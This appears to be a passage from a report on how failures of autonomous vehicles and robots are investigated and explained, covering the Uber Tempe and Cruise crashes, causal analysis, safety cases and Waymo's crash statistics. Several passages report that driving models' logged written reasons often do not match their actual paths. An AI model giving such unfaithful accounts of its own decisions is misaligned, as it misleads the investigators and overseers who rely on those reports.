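The draft lets the robot store a reason with each decision but does not require one. In its example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs "obstacle detected". Two of the robot's eight infrared sensors have higher readings than the rest, so an investigator could partly check that reason. The draft includes no test of whether a logged reason actually produced the decision.

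*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that a robot's black box also store the successive internal states of its ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This could work for a program that reasons in explicit steps. The box could also store a neural network's internal states, but these are long lists of numbers that an investigator could not interpret.

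The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often. These intervals may suit a slow indoor robot, but a car at 45 mph travels 40 metres in two seconds.

The draft lists accident investigators, designers and operators as users of the data, but has no rules about who may read it or when. Its protection against tampering is also weak. Each entry ends with a checksum, a number computed from the contents, which reveals accidental damage. Because the checksum is not cryptographic, anyone who alters an entry could compute a new one.

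Trials so far have used staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these trials, in which volunteers acted out an accident while one of them wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the injured person and witnesses, then compared their statements with data from the black box to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Because the organisers know the script, they can check whether the investigators reach the right answer.

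### Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

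| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
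| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no direction of travel. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it predicted a collision, another rule delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this rule because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

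The car had detected her early enough to stop. Uber's software limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under these limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any point in the first 3.5 seconds after detection would therefore have given the car enough room to stop.

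The log records the changing labels, but to see why they mattered, an investigator also had to know that the system discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The log does not record what in the lidar data made the labels change. Uber could fix the fault without knowing this, by keeping an object's history when its label changes. An ethical black box that made an entry every two seconds would have recorded only two or three of the labels.

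Much of what went wrong was due to management. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and in autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the accident with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

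The NTSB also used records to check the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Video showed her looking down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds. A television programme was streaming on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

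A better explanation during the drive would hardly have helped the operator. Four seconds before impact, an accurate message about the system's assessment would have been "stationary vehicle, not in our path", which would have reassured her. She had a clear line of sight to the woman and would have seen her if she had looked.

Engineers had a better opportunity to find the fault before the accident. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Someone assigned to examine an ordinary log of those encounters could have found the fault by comparing the labels and predicted paths with what the pedestrians did. A design review could have found the missing provision for jaywalkers even without a log.

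### San Francisco: a collision on the wrong side

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed two reports it had commissioned with the California Public Utilities Commission. For one, the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical cause, and for the other, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

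Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable. To avoid it, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when the woman landed in its lane. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. A human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

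The car drove on because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a place to stop. The car moved off and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only after its left rear wheel had turned at a different rate from the others, which put the system into a fault state. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

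The pedestrian's label was intermittent here too, but Exponent ruled this out as a contributing factor because, after a collision, the software treats all objects other than vehicles alike. Investigators had to know how each system used the label to tell that intermittent labeling was central in Tempe but irrelevant in San Francisco.

If the car had announced "side collision, pulling over", the explanation would have been faithful to the car's reasoning but wrong about what had happened on the street, like the Concept-Wrapper Network's report of a stopped vehicle near a traffic cone. A remote assistant who saw the message next to the side-camera image might have noticed the contradiction, but the car was moving again within about two seconds of its first stop, too soon for an assistant to connect and look. A rule that the car must stay stopped after any collision until a person has checked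 the cameras would have prevented the dragging, with or without an explanation. Designers decide whether to include such a rule, just as Cruise chose the manoeuvre for side collisions.

### When an accident has two causes

Investigators often use the but-for test, under which something caused an accident if the accident would not have happened without it. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) applies this test to a collision between a red car that was overtaking and a green car that was accelerating towards it. The collision would not have happened without both actions, so each is a cause.

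The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian from a car's camera, and there is also mud on the part of the lens where she would appear. Write V = 1 if the van is there, M = 1 if the lens is muddy and H = 1 if the car hits her. Then

H = V ∨ M

which means that the car hits her if at least one of the two is present. Both are present. Take away the van and the mud still hides her; clean the lens and the van does. Neither passes the but-for test, although the accident plainly had a cause.

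Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause solves this by allowing a contingency, a hypothetical change to the other variables. In simplified form, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. Under some contingency, the outcome still occurs if X keeps its actual value, but does not occur if X has a different value.
3. X = x includes nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

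To test the mud, take the contingency in which the van is absent (V = 0). The car then hits the woman if the lens is muddy and not if it is clean, so the mud is an actual cause. The same reasoning applies to the van. (The full definition restricts which contingencies count. A later version by Halpern holds other variables only at their actual values, and under that version the van and the mud are a cause jointly.)

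A company that neglected its robot's lenses could truthfully argue that cleaning them would have made no difference in this accident, because the pedestrian was behind a van. The lenses still need cleaning, because the next pedestrian may be in view.

A related measure, the degree of responsibility, is based on the smallest set of changes that includes a change to the factor and would have prevented the outcome. The factor's score is 1 divided by the number of changes in that set. The mud and the van each score 1/2, because removing one would have prevented the outcome only if the other was removed too. The red and green cars each score 1. The scores measure causal roles, and a court might still blame one driver much more than the other.

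*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) applies actual causality to a model of a fatal crash involving Uber, Volvo and a safety driver. In the model, the car changes course if any of the three intervenes and crashes if none does. Investigators need sensors and logs to establish who intervened. If nobody did, each failure to intervene is a cause under the but-for test, because any one intervention would have prevented the crash. But the model's equations alone do not distinguish a driver who looked away from a carmaker whose braking system another company had switched off. That requires a variable for the decision to switch it off. Whoever chooses the variables therefore strongly influences who appears as a cause.

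### Searching for the obstacles behind a crash

When an accident has many possible causes, testing every combination by hand is impractical. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) automate the search in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. They test their method on a simulated car, which a neural network steers around obstacles on a track using lidar.

The method takes one crash and a simulator that can rerun it with some of the obstacles removed. It doesn't need access to the inside of the network. It returns the smallest set of obstacles it can find that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. The set can include only obstacles that the car had observed, since one further down the track could not have influenced it.

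The crash must also match the original one. In one example, the car still crashed after the researchers removed an obstacle, but in a different place, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original accident. Users have to define what counts as the same failure, which here means hitting the same obstacle.

An exhaustive search tries every subset of the observed obstacles. Ten obstacles have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subsets, and each needs a simulation. The responsibility-guided search tries to avoid most of them:

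1. It removes random groups of obstacles, runs the simulation each time, and notes which removals change the crash.
2. It estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest such group that contains it. An obstacle whose removal is enough by itself scores 1, and one that matters only as part of a pair scores 1/2.
3. It starts with an empty track and adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
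4. Optionally, it tries every subset of that set to find a smaller explanation.

Elimelech and colleagues compared the methods on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. With 200 random removals, the median results were:

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search with step 4 | Guided search without step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 runs, 2 obstacles | 237 runs, 2 obstacles | 205 runs, 5 obstacles |
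| 9 | 192 runs, 2.5 obstacles | 342 runs, 2.5 obstacles | 206 runs, 6 obstacles |
| 12 | 1,024 runs, 3 obstacles | 335 runs, 3 obstacles | 207 runs, 7 obstacles |
| 15 | 1,152 runs, 3 obstacles | 399 runs, 3 obstacles | 207 runs, 7.5 obstacles |

On the hardest tracks, the guided search found equally small explanations with about a third of the simulations, but on the easiest tracks the random removals alone took more simulations than trying everything. With 100 removals, the version without step 4 needed only 109 simulations on tracks with 15 obstacles, but it returned a median of 9.5 obstacles, which narrows down the cause very little.

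*Why do self-driving cars crash?* (The Brighter Side of News) reports the team's claim that the algorithm needs "orders of magnitude" less computation. The table shows a saving that large only for the version without step 4 and when the random removals are not counted.

The method finds obstacles that are sufficient for a crash, which helps engineers create new test cases, but it does not establish which obstacles the crash depended on. In the example of the van and the mud, each is sufficient, so the method could return either one, and an engineer who fixed only that one would leave the other in place. Elimelech and colleagues plan to look for the smallest sets of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash, which they say may suit failure explanation better.

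A real accident would also be harder to analyse than these simulations, in which the same obstacles always produce the same drive. After a crash on a street, investigators would first have to build a simulation that reproduces it, including how other people moved, or they would be explaining a different event.

### From a finding to a repair

The Tempe investigation shows how specific findings led to specific changes:

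| Finding | Main evidence | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| A new label erased the woman's earlier positions | Log and software design | The software keeps an object's history |
| The design did not provide for jaywalkers | Software design | Crossing away from a crosswalk became a possible goal for pedestrians |
| A rule delayed braking by one second | Log and software design | Uber removed the rule, and the car now also brakes hard when it can only soften an impact |
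| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Vehicle design | It stays on while Uber's software drives |
| The operator was looking away | Video and streaming records | Two people ride in each car |

Uber then ran the accident again in simulation with its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided the collision. An explanation needs this kind of counterfactual test, but this one covered a single accident and relies on Uber's account of the result. Because the software differed in several ways at once, the test can't show which change was enough to avoid the collision. It also doesn't show how often the new version brakes unnecessarily. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

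The NTSB makes recommendations but does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages over an accident. One of its recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, concerned what the agency should require of companies that test automated cars, according to NHTSA's reply (2020). NHTSA then has to decide whether to act on the recommendation.

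Sanctions can also depend on how a company accounts for an accident. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the San Francisco accident. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

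### How a true account can mislead

Cruise's first account of the accident was incomplete but accurate in saying that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders were fixated on correcting media reports that blamed the Cruise car. More than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before the company met regulators the next day. Staff intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists received a version of the video that ended before the Cruise car reached the pedestrian.

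The choice of question made this account convenient. Asking why the pedestrian was in front of the car leads to the Nissan, while asking why the car moved after it had stopped leads to Cruise's collision software and map. A formal causal analysis allows the same choice, because someone has to define the outcome and list the possible causes. In Elimelech and colleagues' experiments, only obstacles can be causes, which excludes the shape of the track and the neural network that steered into the obstacle. That is reasonable for engineers who want to know which situations make their controller fail. But a company that presented the result to the public as the cause of a crash would have excluded its own software before the analysis began.

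If a vehicle logs written reasons for its manoeuvres, a company could present them as the actual reasons after an accident. However, tests of current driving models often find that the text does not match the vehicle's path. Before accepting the text as a cause, investigators would need to run the model again with the text changed and check whether the path changes too.

Commissioned reports also have limits. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The firm's clients included General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about those at General Motors. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, so outsiders can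 read its conclusion about the side collision but can't check much of the evidence for it.

In Tempe, the NTSB also relied on data that Uber supplied, but it could compare the car's recorded motion with separate data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had labelled the pedestrian, so the investigators had only Uber's log for that.

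## How explanations enter a safety case

A safety case has to justify a claim about future journeys, whereas accident investigators explain something that has already happened. An explanation therefore strengthens a safety case only if it also holds in situations the engineers have not tested.

### Claims, context, strategy and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim stands at the top, next to the context in which it should hold. A strategy explains how several smaller claims add up to the main one, and the smallest claims rest on evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide reusable trees of this kind for learned components. For the pedestrian detector in the car at the crossing, the tree might contain:

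| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector meets the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to it |
| Context | Marked crossings in one city, in daylight, at up to 30 mph |
| Assumption | Those requirements are the right ones |
| Strategy | Argue separately about how engineers developed the detector and how they installed it in the car |
| Evidence | Records of the training data, test results for the network, trials of the whole car |

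AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In one of its examples, the detector must identify people on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers then turn this into a requirement that the box the network draws around a person be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. A detector that drew no boxes would meet that requirement, so the safety case also needs a limit on how many people the detector may miss.

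The method covers only the learned component, so engineers have to use the safety case for the whole car to justify the assumption about the requirements. None of the method's 17 listed activities involves explaining the model, but engineers can still add an explanation to the tree as evidence, for instance to support a claim that the detector reacts to people and not to the painted stripes. They can also make a claim about explainability itself, such as that investigators will be able to find out why the car failed to stop, but they then need evidence for that claim too.

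### Method, context and format

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a tree of claims about explainability. The main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. To support it, a developer must show that the explanations use the right method, reach the right people at the right time and in the right setting, and come in a format those people understand.

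A suitable method produces the kind of explanation the claim is about, whether of single decisions or of the whole model, and is faithful enough for the purpose. Ward and Habli cite work on three ways post-hoc explanations can mislead even when they closely match a model's outputs. The explanations may not capture causes, several very different ones may match equally well, and a tiny change in the input may produce a very different explanation.

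The right time to give an explanation depends on the product. A diagnostic tool may need to give a doctor one with every diagnosis, whereas Ward and Habli think that an autonomous vehicle may need to give one only after an incident. In *Interpretability requirements*, his guidance for the University of York, Ward notes that projects differ in why they need explanations. One may need to explain accidents for legal reasons, while another cannot permit any accident and needs to predict what its model will do.

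Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Doctors work in the same order, so Ward and Habli count the system's logic as transparent, although neither network is readable. They regard this explanation as faithful by definition, but that does not follow. A doctor can see the map but not how the second network uses it, and small details in the map could influence the diagnosis in ways its labels do not show, much as information leaks through a concept layer.

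### A delivery robot and twelve wheelchair users

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on a town's pavements. A learned planner decides when to stop, using a concept layer that includes a "person ahead" score. In 3,000 test encounters with people, the robot stopped every time, but only 12 of those people were in wheelchairs.

A robot that failed to stop for 22% of wheelchair users would still pass all 12 tests about one time in 20. The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate for wheelchair users is below 22%. The same calculation for all 3,000 encounters together gives a limit of 0.1%. The company can apply this lower limit to wheelchair users only if the robot treats them like everyone else, and an explanation could support that premise.

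Ward and Habli expect the safety case to grow in versions as the model develops, with different explanations at each stage:

| Stage | What explanations are for | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Finding weaknesses in the data | The recordings contain few wheelchair users |
| Model learning | Helping to design the model | The planner relies on a person's walking movement, so engineers reconsider its inputs |
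| Model verification | Finding weaknesses in the model | The "person ahead" score stays low for someone who is sitting |
| Deployment | Understanding single decisions | The robot blocked a doorway because it detected a person inside |

By the time of release, the company claims that its explanation shows why the robot stops, and that the reason is the same for wheelchair users as for people on foot. Each part of the pattern then needs evidence, and an assessor can look for the objection that would defeat it:

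| Part of the pattern | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Method: right kind | Scores and decisions for all 3,000 encounters | The company selected the encounters |
| Method: faithful | With "person ahead" set to zero, the robot drives on; changes to other scores have no such effect | The robot still stops, so something else makes it stop |
| Time | Engineers ran this experiment on the version they intend to release | They ran it on an earlier version |
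| Setting | The assessor can repeat it on scenes of their own choice | Only the company's staff can run it |
| Audience | The results reach the person who decides on release | Only customers see the explanations, in an app |
| Format | Assessors use the results to predict what the robot will do in new scenes, including its failures | They predict no better than they do from video alone |

Suppose the assessor watches the 12 wheelchair recordings and notices that a companion was walking beside the wheelchair in every one. Engineers edit the companion out of the images, along with the companion's shadow. The "person ahead" score drops and the robot drives on. The explanation was faithful, since the score did control the stopping, but the robot was stopping for the companion. The 0.1% limit no longer applies to wheelchair users, and the company has to collect new data and test again. (A tester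 who thought of sending a wheelchair user out alone would have found the fault in an afternoon, without any explanation.)

The example also shows a gap in the pattern. A robot could satisfy every row of the table, and so count as sufficiently interpretable, but still be unsafe because, as its faithful and timely explanations show, it ignores people in wheelchairs. The safety case therefore also needs to show how explanations lead to a lower risk of harm, for example through a rule that the company must repair the faults they reveal before releasing the robot. Ward and Habli leave a more concrete link between explanations and safety properties to future work.

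### Explanations as evidence for a ventilator model

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) develop part of a safety case that uses explanations as evidence. Their neural network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia.

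Jia and colleagues first had to justify the choice of an opaque model. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the network scored 0.923, while the best readable model they tried scored 0.827. They then used three kinds of explanation:

- **Influential training examples.** They trained one network with, and one without, patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. For a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed, they estimated how each training example had affected the prediction. Three of the patients who had needed the tube again were among the 15 most harmful examples, so the researchers left that group out of the training data.
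- **Importance scores.** Sedation, oxygen supply and ventilator mode influenced the predictions most, while age, gender and ethnicity had little influence. This agreed with clinicians' expectations and a published checklist.
- **Counterfactuals.** For one patient, a search found three sets of changes that would reverse the prediction. Each changed at least five of the 25 inputs, which the researchers took as a sign that the prediction was robust.

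Parts of this evidence are weak. Two of the methods each covered only one patient, and although the search returned three examples, a smaller change might also reverse the prediction. The importance scores are averages across the whole dataset, so they could hide a group of patients for whom the network relies on something else.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In their diagram, they mark the claim about robustness as unfinished and leave the claims about data quality and correct software undeveloped. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety on their own, and that a hospital would often need clinical trials as well. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation, and Jia and colleagues accept Rudin's point that a post-hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere. Even a perfect explanation would only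 describe what the model does, so a clinician would still have to judge whether that behaviour is right.

Engineers could trace a robot's bad decision back to training examples in much the same way. If a planner drives on when it should stop, they can estimate which recorded drives led it to do so. Checking importance scores against expert knowledge works better for a planner with named inputs, such as distance and speed, than for camera images, where the highlighted regions may not match anything a person would name. For images, Jia and colleagues prefer methods that use human concepts.

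The robustness check needs more adaptation. Doctors do not want a small change in one reading to reverse a prediction, but a car's decision should change when a pedestrian steps half a metre from the kerb into the road. Engineers would have to specify which small changes should affect the decision, such as that step, and which should not, such as a different coat colour.

The clinician's judgement is the hardest part to transfer to robots. The ventilator network is meant to advise a doctor, who can reject any prediction, but a driverless robot acts before anyone reads its explanation. People therefore have to make that judgement before the robot is released, using recorded and simulated scenes, and it may not hold in other scenes.

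### Can anyone prove that an explanation is correct?

In a white paper, Delseny and colleagues considered this question for certification. They reasoned that if engineers could explain a model's behaviour precisely and correctly, an authority could assess the system with a proper understanding of its design. But they found that engineers still lacked concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct.

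The experts also thought that the need for explanations depends on who is in control. A person who reviews a system's decisions has to understand them, while someone who takes over in an emergency mainly needs to know the system's function, its limits and what to do next. Before a fully autonomous vehicle may operate, its developers have to give strong guarantees about its behaviour. Explanations would help mainly after a catastrophic failure, when engineers look for the cause and for other situations that share it. The experts did not settle whether, or how far, certification needs explainability.

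Researchers have since become much better at showing that an explanation is wrong. They can overwrite a driving model's written reason and see whether its path changes. They can also measure how much influence passes through concepts that are supposedly absent, as Rountree and colleagues did for the Concept-Wrapper Network architecture.

These experiments can refute an explanation, but they cannot prove it correct across a whole operational design domain, because they cover only the scenes the researchers tried. The main exception is a model simple enough to read and check formally, if the company deploys that same model.

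In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) catalogue arguments and evidence for safety cases, mainly for generative models. The catalogue includes causal and explanatory arguments and evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. Yet they also write that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms. Their templates therefore have a place for evidence that engineers cannot yet supply for the largest models. They observe that developers often argue instead that a system is no worse than the people or machines it replaces.

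### How many miles without a death?

If self-driving cars cause less harm per mile than human drivers, an assessor can conclude that the cars are safer without knowing why they brake. The assessor still needs to know how much driving is enough to support that conclusion.

Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want n to be so large that a car with a death rate of p would be unlikely to have a clean record by luck. For a confidence level C, that means

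(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny,

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so n = 3.0/p, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

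That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so by the same formula a company would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars caused few enough deaths and injuries.

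The formula also assumes that the car, its software and the roads stay the same throughout. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one researcher defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even under these ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, its sister company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. This mileage does not complete the proof, because the calculation requires that distance without a death, and Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. The American average also includes motorways and country roads, where conditions are different.

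Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed paper behind its figures, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. At the human rate Waymo now uses, 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 over that distance, so 85% fewer means about 2. Because these numbers are so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 98%.

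Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison to all 271.3 million miles. The counts below include every crash of each type involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo (approximate) | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
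| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The figures for human drivers involve some judgement. For example, Waymo raises the human drivers' injury crash rate because they do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75% instead of 82%, which is still large.

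Researchers outside the company reached the same general conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, read crash descriptions and counted the crashes a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less common than with human drivers.

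Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own analysis found that its rate of crashes with reported injuries in San Francisco was 90% lower. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they count different kinds of crash, but they show how much the result depends on which crashes are counted. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Collision Repair Mag gives the distance there as about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes at the study's average rate, too few for the Austin figure to mean much.

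The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two features of the service that make the comparison more favourable to Waymo. During the study, Waymo's cars did not use motorways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. They also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash.

### Can a safety case do without explanations?

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a safety case can succeed without explanations. Comparing its injury rate with that of human drivers measures safety directly, whereas nobody has shown that explanations reduce accidents on the road. The licensing of human drivers offers weaker support. Examiners pass drivers after a short test without being able to inspect how they make decisions, but they already know a great deal about how people behave. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat. A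 neural network may not, so its success in one situation is weaker evidence about the next.

A crash rate also reveals little about rare hazards. Suppose some situation arises once in every 50 million miles, and the car seriously injures someone each time. Waymo's record would have included about five such crashes, making the total number of serious crashes 8 instead of 3 and the reduction 86% instead of 95%. The car would still be much safer than a human driver on average, but if all five victims were wheelchair users, that average would not show that the car was acceptably safe for them. Engineers could also repair the fault if they knew about it. CBT News notes that Waymo's good results coincide with several recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents, so a low crash rate has not settled whether specific faults are acceptable.

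New places are another difficulty. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which its table lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and cars no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. Despite Waymo's good record elsewhere, its cars could not handle floods in Atlanta and it suspended its service there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). None of the cities in the comparison has much snow.

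A large fleet can quickly gather crash statistics on new software. To show with 95% confidence that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a company needs to drive about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21) without a serious crash. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million in June, so its fleet covers 14 million miles in less than a month. A newcomer with 100 test cars, the fleet size Kalra and Paddock use, would need about eight months for every major change. Either company would be driving those miles among the public, so crash statistics would reveal a dangerous update only after it had hurt people.

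Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough to release, and only afterwards uses crash statistics to check whether that decision was sound. Other evidence therefore has to justify the first miles. Explanations could be part of that evidence, though simulation, track tests and supervised driving could also provide it.

The researcher who defended the mileage calculation has studied with colleagues how the two kinds of evidence combine. According to the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, they ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence people had in a car before it went on the road. They conclude that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on this earlier confidence.

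An explanation could give engineers more confidence in the delivery robot than tests alone. Suppose they think that the robot either has no fault with wheelchair users or has one that makes it fail in 20% of encounters. A faulty robot would pass 12 tests in a row about 7% of the time. If the engineers gave the fault a 50% probability before the tests, 12 passes would reduce that to about 6%. If a well-tested explanation had already reduced the probability to 10%, the same passes would bring it below 1%.

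The calculation gives the same result if the explanation is false but the engineers believe it. The 1% then describes only their confidence, and the robot is as dangerous as before. An assessor can guard against this by having the company write down, before the robots enter a new town, which situations the explanation implies the robots will handle and which they will not. Supervised trials in that town can then show whether the engineers' confidence was justified.

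## What standards and laws require

Some companies put explanations in a safety case because their engineers find them useful. Few rules require this, although many require something that sounds similar. A rule could require an explanation of an individual decision, such as why a car did not stop for a particular woman at a crossing. It could also require general transparency, such as a manual that says what the system is for and where it fails. Other possible requirements are recorded data, human oversight (someone who can understand the system and stop it) and a safety argument backed by evidence.

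Companies choose whether to follow a standard, but following one can have legal effect. When the European Union recognises a standard as "harmonised", a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to have met the legal requirements it covers.

### Standards that ask for an argument

ISO 26262 requires a safety case, and ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk from a system's limitations is acceptable. Neither standard requires a car to explain its decisions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) notes that the first version of ISO 21448 covered only driver assistance with a low level of automation. The 2022 edition covers all levels of automation.

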